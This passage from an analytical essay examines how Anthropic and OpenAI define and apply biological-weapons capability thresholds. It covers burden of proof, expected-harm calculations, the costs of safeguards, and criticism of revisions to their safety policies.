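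For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also relied on its verdict on Mythos Preview, which it had reached under the old wording. This was reasonable, because Mythos Preview's weaknesses in reasoning and judgment count against it under either definition. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi still regretted that the company used the comparison to justify skipping much of the manual testing, arguing that it is important to keep up good habits.

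Anthropic's concern has also shifted from models giving people new capabilities to models speeding up people who already have them. It judged that both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. In the summary of its Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic was uncertain how much the model might accelerate people who already have the expertise. The new CB-2 threshold covers acceleration only if it amounts to replacing a specialist, so it leaves out the effect Anthropic is most uncertain about.

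OpenAI has not changed its upper threshold, Critical. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and presented its biological tests as ruling out Critical, although it had not published a concrete measure of that level. Without one, outsiders can hardly judge whether a model that fails those tests is below Critical.

GPT-6 Astra has reached Critical in cybersecurity, but OpenAI does not appear to have said the same about biology. General reasoning presumably helps in both fields, so the difference may mean that Critical in biology requires more than general competence. It may equally be because a model's ability to attack computers is much easier to test than its abilities in biology.

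### Why one missing step can decide the verdict

Critics of the Mythos 5 decision say that any threshold describing a finished weapon is biased toward finding that a model has not crossed it, even when the developer acts in good faith. The developer can reach that finding by identifying one step the model cannot do, but needs evidence about every step from design to release to conclude that the model has crossed. Nobody can ethically test the whole sequence, so the evidence for crossing is always incomplete, and the developer can nearly always point to a weak step.

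An example with invented numbers shows how strong it can be. Suppose a weapon takes six steps, and evaluators think a model is 80% likely to be good enough at each of them. If the six judgments are independent, then:

chance that the model is good enough at all six = 0.8⁶ = 26%

The evaluators would conclude that the model has probably not crossed the threshold, even though it is probably good enough at each step. They would need to be about 89% confident in each step to reach even odds that the model has crossed it.

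The same reasoning and planning skills are useful at many steps, so a model that has them is more likely to be good enough at all six than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests. If the chance is 80% at each step and one underlying skill decides them all, the chance of crossing the threshold is 80%, not the 26% that multiplication gives. Evaluators who consider each step in isolation will therefore tend to underrate a model whose strength is general.

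A failed test may not identify a missing step either. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker can complete some stages of a biological attack by more than one route. A model that is useless on one route may still help with another. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance of completing the stage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

The bias depends on the burden of proof as well as the wording. CB-1 also describes a finished weapon, which someone must both make and deploy, yet Anthropic has treated every recent model as above it. Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, so doubt about a step was a reason to apply them. For CB-2, it gave its best judgment of whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, and doubt about a step made it more likely to conclude that the model had not.

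Anthropic called its judgment on Mythos 5 "much less clear", and under its 2025 rule that judgment would probably have led to a precautionary designation. Narrow wording therefore keeps general progress below a threshold only while a developer can act on its best judgment. If the developer must instead rule out a crossing, a strong general model will eventually make that impossible, however the threshold is defined.

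### Warning levels tied to bottlenecks

One proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would address a single bottleneck and rest on a result that a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. The developer would commit in advance to the result that triggers more protection. Partial evidence would then be a reason to act, and a developer that did nothing would have to explain why.

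Google DeepMind already has something similar in the alert thresholds that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may have reached in 2025. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 also work like an intermediate level, since they restrict a model that has not crossed CB-2. But the company seems to have added them without committing beforehand to a result that would require them.

Suppose a model crosses a threshold when it halves the time that non-specialists need for a design task relevant to biological weapons. A strong but harmless science model would probably cross it. For example, a new model that is better at reading papers and writing code might cut the task from 40 hours to 20. It would cross the threshold even if it saved just as much time on a similar task in vaccine design, which would show that its advantage is not specific to weapons.

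The developer could use the vaccine task as a control and count only the extra gain on the weapons task. The general model would then stay below the level because its extra gain is zero, even though an attacker who uses it would still finish in half the time. A control can help explain a developer's decision by showing where a gain comes from, but subtracting the general part would understate the danger.

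Another option is to choose bottlenecks that occur only in weapons work, but there are few of them. The nearest public example is the screening-evasion test, which Anthropic does not rely on. A developer would also have to keep its list of such bottlenecks secret, as Anthropic did with its list of CBRN capabilities, so the public could not hold the developer to the list.

False alarms matter less if the first warning level triggers a modest step, such as a larger trial or an outside review, and only later levels bring restrictions on users. A harmless science model would cross the first level but avoid the later ones only if the trial or review could clear it. However, developers have rarely cleared a strong model at the lower threshold.

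### A limit on expected harm

A developer could also set a limit on the harm that a model is expected to add. Anterola and colleagues recommend expected harm as the basis for thresholds on misuse, and they calculate a model's contribution as a difference:

additional expected harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success, each marked 1 with the model and 0 without it. A science model that changes none of these values adds no expected harm, so it cannot cross the limit, however capable it is. A model that makes attackers more likely to succeed counts in proportion to the harm it adds, whether its ability is general or specific to weapons. In principle, a threshold should distinguish between models by the harm they add.

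The difficulty is that most strong models fall in between. In an example with invented numbers, an attack has four stages. A person without the model has a 20% chance of completing each of the first three, which depend on knowledge, and a 1% chance of completing the last, which is physical. The model doubles the chance of completing each of the first three stages and does not change the chance of completing the last. There are ten attempts a year, and each success kills 10,000 people.

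expected deaths without the model = 10 × (0.2³ × 0.01) × 10,000 = 8

expected deaths with the model = 10 × (0.4³ × 0.01) × 10,000 = 64

The model adds 56 expected deaths a year, so it would cross a limit of 50 through general competence alone. With five attempts a year instead of ten, it would add 28 and stay below the limit. As with Google DeepMind's threshold, whether the model crosses depends partly on how many people try, which nobody knows.

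Anterola and colleagues did not propose a number for biology because they lacked values for the attempts and the harm, as well as agreed tests of the later physical stages. They use the method only to identify what evidence is missing. Righetti fills such gaps with estimates in a model for GovAI, but the model's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is so wide that it would be unclear whether a limit set within it had been exceeded.

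Anterola and colleagues had much more data for cyberattacks. Surveys of victims and figures on security spending support an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In an illustrative calculation, they estimate the additional harm from advanced models, offered through a public interface, at about $68 billion a year. They compare this with $1 billion, the property damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The difference is large enough that large errors in the inputs would not change the conclusion, but no one has shown a similar margin for biology.

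Their cyber calculation also leaves out a model's benefits, such as better defences. When they assumed that defenders' use of AI offset 75% of the most common attacks, the total fell to about $31 billion. Whether to count benefits would also matter in biology, where a strong science model might speed up the development of vaccines and diagnostics. A limit on gross harm would not count these benefits, while a limit on net harm would require the developer to estimate them, another unknown quantity.

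Even in cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues use a capability test as the trigger. Under their proposed minimum standard, a model needs stronger safeguards if it ever completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a set amount of computation. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. An equivalent test for biology would have to replace the weapon with a harmless organism. A model could then cross the threshold by running an ordinary laboratory project from start to finish, which many developers of science models are trying to achieve.

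## Did the developers intend every capable science model to cross the threshold?

"Intended" could mean that the developers foresaw this outcome when they wrote their thresholds, that they accepted it once it happened, or that they wanted it as policy. Their public statements show that OpenAI foresaw at least part of it and both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted it. There is little sign that either company wanted it.

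### What the developers foresaw

OpenAI came closest to predicting that scientific progress would take its models across the threshold. It wrote in the introduction to version 2 of its framework, in April 2025, that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science", and that these systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. Until then, it had relied on its models' limitations to keep them safe. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that the "same underlying capabilities" drive both progress and potential misuse. If so, a company can hardly advance scientific progress without also increasing the potential for misuse, and OpenAI accordingly forecast that its upcoming models would reach High.

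That forecast was about OpenAI's own next models. It did not mention cheap models or say how good at science a model would have to be. The definition of the High threshold doesn't specify this either. AI Lab Watch objected that it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or 100% of them. Among the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model, that would be either 2,000 people or all 20 million. OpenAI should have expected almost any good scientific assistant to cross the threshold if it had the lower figure in mind, but with the higher figure it could have expected to build many excellent science models before one crossed.

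Anthropic made its clearest forecast after it wrote the CBRN-3 threshold, whose wording dates from October 2024. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 early the next year, it acknowledged a "very real possibility" that models in the near future would need ASL-3, given the pace of progress. But the company had probably always expected to reach the threshold through normal product development. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's Nick Joseph praised the policy for putting safety teams under the same pressure as product teams, since Anthropic could earn nothing from a model that reached ASL-3 until it could deploy the model safely. The policy would not create that pressure if Anthropic's products were unlikely to reach the threshold.

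Holden Karnofsky, who later led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, proposed a narrower trigger in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He warned that easy tests would stop providing either reassurance or clear signs of danger as models improved. He suggested pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For biology, a model might have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model did well on that, no practical test would remain, and the developer should assume a strong possibility that it had the dangerous capability.

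In practice, developers applied the label much earlier. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 when the easy tests were no longer useful, before anyone had finished a study resembling a limit eval. The Boston laboratory trial was fairly close to a limit eval, and novices with mid-2025 models completed its core tasks no more often than novices without them. By Karnofsky's standard, those models would probably have stayed below the threshold, although he does not specify what a developer should do while a hard test is still running. If-then commitments alone therefore do not place every capable science model above the threshold. That also requires a rule for how to treat models that have passed the easy tests but have not yet been given the hard ones.

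### What they accepted and what they wanted

Both companies accepted this outcome when they chose such a rule. Under OpenAI's framework, staff should start work on safeguards when a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision that it has. In June 2025, OpenAI added that it would not be acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection is enough. Kaplan similarly defended the designation of Opus 4 as a precaution, because Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

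Anthropic has since made the protections harder to withdraw. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, says the company now commits to maintaining at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also reports that it introduced the safeguards at "reasonable costs".

Anthropic does not seem to have wanted every capable science model to cross the threshold. It lists the ambiguity of its thresholds among the parts of its plan that did not work. It also reserved the right to remove ASL-3 from Opus 4, which would have made little sense if it wanted every strong model to keep it.

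OpenAI comes closer to intending that every capable science model cross the threshold. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, its strategy for defending against biological threats, commits the company to advancing safeguards alongside capability and expanding access for qualified defenders. In effect, OpenAI would protect every model that is strong in biology and let trusted people past the protections. But its goal here is the safeguards, which it could apply to every model without classifying every model as High.

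### The case for capturing them all

Those who think the threshold is meant to capture every capable science model can point to the danger itself. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the central worry as a model that could serve as "a virtual substitute for an expert adviser" on making weapons. Much of what would make a virologist useful in that role, such as knowing why an experiment failed and which papers to trust, also makes her good at her job. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) adds that jargon makes the published literature largely incomprehensible to outsiders. A model that explains this literature well removes an obstacle to making a weapon, even if it has no knowledge of weapons.

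On this view, general skill is itself the hazard that the threshold should catch. The Frontier Model Forum's account of the industry consensus supports this reading of the text, because it counts specialised knowledge, troubleshooting guidance and procedural instruction as relevant help if they meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled person needs to create a biological threat. The view is weakest on the size of the effect, because the laboratory trials have not yet shown that a good adviser enables many novices to complete the work.

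Supporters can also deny that the lower threshold was ever meant to tell models apart. It might instead mark the point after which developers can't rely on a model's ignorance and have to rely on safeguards. Similarly, a building code that requires sprinklers above a certain height hasn't failed just because a city now builds only towers and all its new buildings have sprinklers.

Anthropic's policy fits this reading well. In March 2025, Anthropic committed to re-evaluating its capability thresholds whenever it adopted a higher level of safeguards. That suggests a series of thresholds, with the company looking for the next one after it reaches each. The Forum likewise recommends using the consensus threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards.

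The strongest practical argument is about cost. Karnofsky's test for a safeguard is whether it reduces expected damage by more than it costs, including the cost of restricting beneficial uses. If *p* is the probability that a model is really above the threshold, *B* is the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* is their cost, then a developer should apply them when:

p × B > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ B

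If safeguards cost half as much as the harm they would prevent, the developer should apply them only if the model is more likely than not to be above the threshold. If they cost a hundredth as much, a 1% chance is enough. As safeguards become cheaper, a developer can sensibly apply them to weaker models, even if the written threshold stays the same.

Wrongly applying Anthropic's safeguards to a harmless model does little damage, because Anthropic designed them to interfere little with legitimate work. In May 2025, it described them as "narrowly focused" on weapons, specifically on extended help with a whole project beyond what was possible without language models. They were not meant to block single, commonly available facts. The filters required only a moderate amount of extra computing, and a biologist whose questions have nothing to do with weapons should seldom notice them.

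Karnofsky also argues that a risk needs an if-then commitment only if the safeguards are hard to put in place. If they are quick and easy, a developer can apply them as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. In 2024, he counted reliable protection against misuse and strong security for model weights among the hard ones. Anthropic has since built a version of both. If these are now easy to extend to each new model, then by this reasoning the lower threshold has largely served its purpose, and the company could keep the safeguards and drop the label.

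### The case against a universal label

Regulators and the public learn nothing about a particular model from a label that every model carries. Anthropic's CB-1 label is already close to universal. It may also hide real jumps in danger, since Claude Haiku 5.5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5 both carry it. OpenAI's scale has the same weakness. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because it hadn't used them in running the policy. That was reasonable if the levels exist only to trigger action, but once every new model is High, the framework can't distinguish a model that has barely reached High from one close to Critical.

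Critics also worry that precautionary labels may make people less attentive to later warnings backed by stronger evidence, if developers keep announcing that a model may help novices make weapons and no attack follows. Anthropic has admitted that its uncertainty makes a weak case to outsiders, which gives this worry some support, but it also blames a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety. Nobody appears to have measured whether the labels reduce attention to later warnings. The absence of an attack would not show that the labels were wrong, since the safeguards are supposed to prevent one.

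Peppin, Reuel and colleagues raise a different objection in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argue that developers are focusing on the wrong part of the risk. They reviewed four studies of language models as sources of information for an attack. Of the three that compared a model with the internet, the early trials by RAND and OpenAI found no significant gain, and Anthropic's reported a "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge its significance. Getting information is also only an early step toward an attack, and they cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials for the later steps.

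They therefore recommend studying the whole chain of steps, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratories, instead of only a model's biological abilities. They also recommend focusing on models developed for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models". These include language models trained for tasks relevant to particular steps in the chain, and specialised tools that work with biological sequences. A general assistant that had become better at biology along with everything else would not be a priority.

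The Boston trial supports the advice about the whole chain, since small gains at individual steps did not add up to more finished projects. The evidence about information has held up less well, because it ends in 2024, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer models help novices much more with written work. Peppin and colleagues anticipated this possibility, writing that their findings do not settle anything about future models and that dismissing the risk would be "irresponsible".

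Their advice to focus on models built for biology fits the upper threshold better than the lower one, because they say the risk from specialised tools comes mainly from states and other sophisticated users. A developer that followed this advice would label fewer general models as having crossed a threshold, but it would also be looking for a different danger from the one the lower threshold covers.

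### The worry that developers will raise the line

Other critics fear the opposite, that a developer will raise or abandon a threshold once it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has conceded that the incentive exists. Williams and Freund report that the company gave it as a reason for version 3.0 of its policy. Under the old policy, reaching higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached them.

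Outside biology, for example, Version 3.0 dropped the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It kept only the higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which it now defines as fitting two years of progress into one. A model that could replace junior researchers without speeding up progress that much would have crossed a threshold under the old policy but would not under Version 3.0. In biology, critics can point out that Anthropic rewrote CB-2 shortly before judging that Mythos 5 fell below it.

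The loss of Anthropic's implied promise to pause drew the most criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI has faced a similar complaint for removing persuasion from its framework in 2025 on the grounds that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* counters that a company has to track risks long before they become problems.

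Karnofsky defended Anthropic's changes to its policy in a personal post. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. In the discussion that followed, he added that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. A commenter replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Both points seem right. Anthropic did keep the power to revise its policy, so a threshold in the policy gives outsiders only limited assurance.

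Williams and Freund offer a better defence. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They also think that if the company had retained a promise to pause and then used an exception to avoid pausing, it would have been tempted to argue that a model added little risk even when it added a lot. They first reacted negatively to the new policy, but came to prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow.

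The cost of safeguards can explain both the worry that developers raise their thresholds and the complaint that every capable model crosses them. Anthropic already has the safeguards for the lower threshold, so declaring that another model has crossed it adds little expense. Even when Anthropic narrowed the wording between CBRN-3 and CB-1, no later model moved below the threshold. The stronger protections for the upper threshold could be very expensive, and Anthropic has placed no model above it. A company that weighs *p* against *C* ÷ *B* in good faith would behave this way, but so would one that simply avoids expense, so Anthropic's designations alone cannot show which explanation is right.

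### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute depends on how narrow the safeguards are. Anthropic's original filters targeted weapons, but it has since put broader ones on some models, including Fable 5. OpenAI's approach was broad from the start. In June 2025, its default for requests with both good and harmful uses, such as those in virology, immunology and genetic engineering, was to give the public high-level insights and withhold enough detail to prevent misuse by novices. It considers step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting potentially risky.

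This help would make our cell-culture model valuable to the student who keeps losing his cultures. If he works with viruses, OpenAI's default may give him only a general explanation when he needs a specific one. An experienced virologist could fill in the missing detail herself. Over-inclusion therefore does the most harm to the legitimate users who would benefit most from the model. OpenAI planned to give vetted institutions fuller access, but this helps a student only if his institution applies and qualifies.

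Suppose biologists ask a model a million legitimate questions a week. A filter that wrongly blocks one in 1,000 stops 1,000 of them, while a filter that blocks one in 20 stops 50,000. If the total burden of the safeguards is also fifty times greater with the second filter, a developer that should act on a 1% chance of danger with the first would need a 50% chance with the second. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its filters "may still occasionally affect legitimate queries". Two people who agree on everything else about biological risk could still disagree about universal capture if one thinks "occasionally" means one in 1,000 and the other thinks it means one in 20.

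The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can get good weapons-specific evidence. Peppin and colleagues ask for studies with clear controls and realistic conditions, which implies that such studies are feasible. OpenAI is more doubtful and describes its own assessments as resting on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make biological weapons. Karnofsky is in between, since he thinks researchers could approximate a real weapons project with harmless tasks as difficult as its hardest parts.

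If he is right, a precautionary label should be temporary, and a developer that never tries to replace it with evidence deserves criticism. If the evidence cannot be obtained, the label will last as long as models keep improving. That would also be awkward for OpenAI's framework, which tracks a category of risk only if tests can "closely track the potential for the severe harm". OpenAI says biology meets that criterion, but a developer that applies a precautionary label admits that its tests could not settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

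The deepest disagreement is about what the label is for. Those who defend a threshold that every capable model crosses mostly see the label as an internal trigger, which still works in that case because its purpose is to ensure that safeguards are in place. Critics mostly see it as a public measurement, which works only if some capable models stay below the threshold. Anthropic originally wanted the label to serve both purposes, because it hoped to put pressure on itself and to persuade others.

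A developer could keep the safeguards on every capable model and report each model's danger separately. Anthropic has moved in this direction with its Risk Reports, which assess overall risk as well as a model's capabilities. It promises to publish them every three to six months, and Williams and Freund welcome them as a real gain in openness. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, so readers who learn nothing from the threshold label still depend largely on the company's own account.
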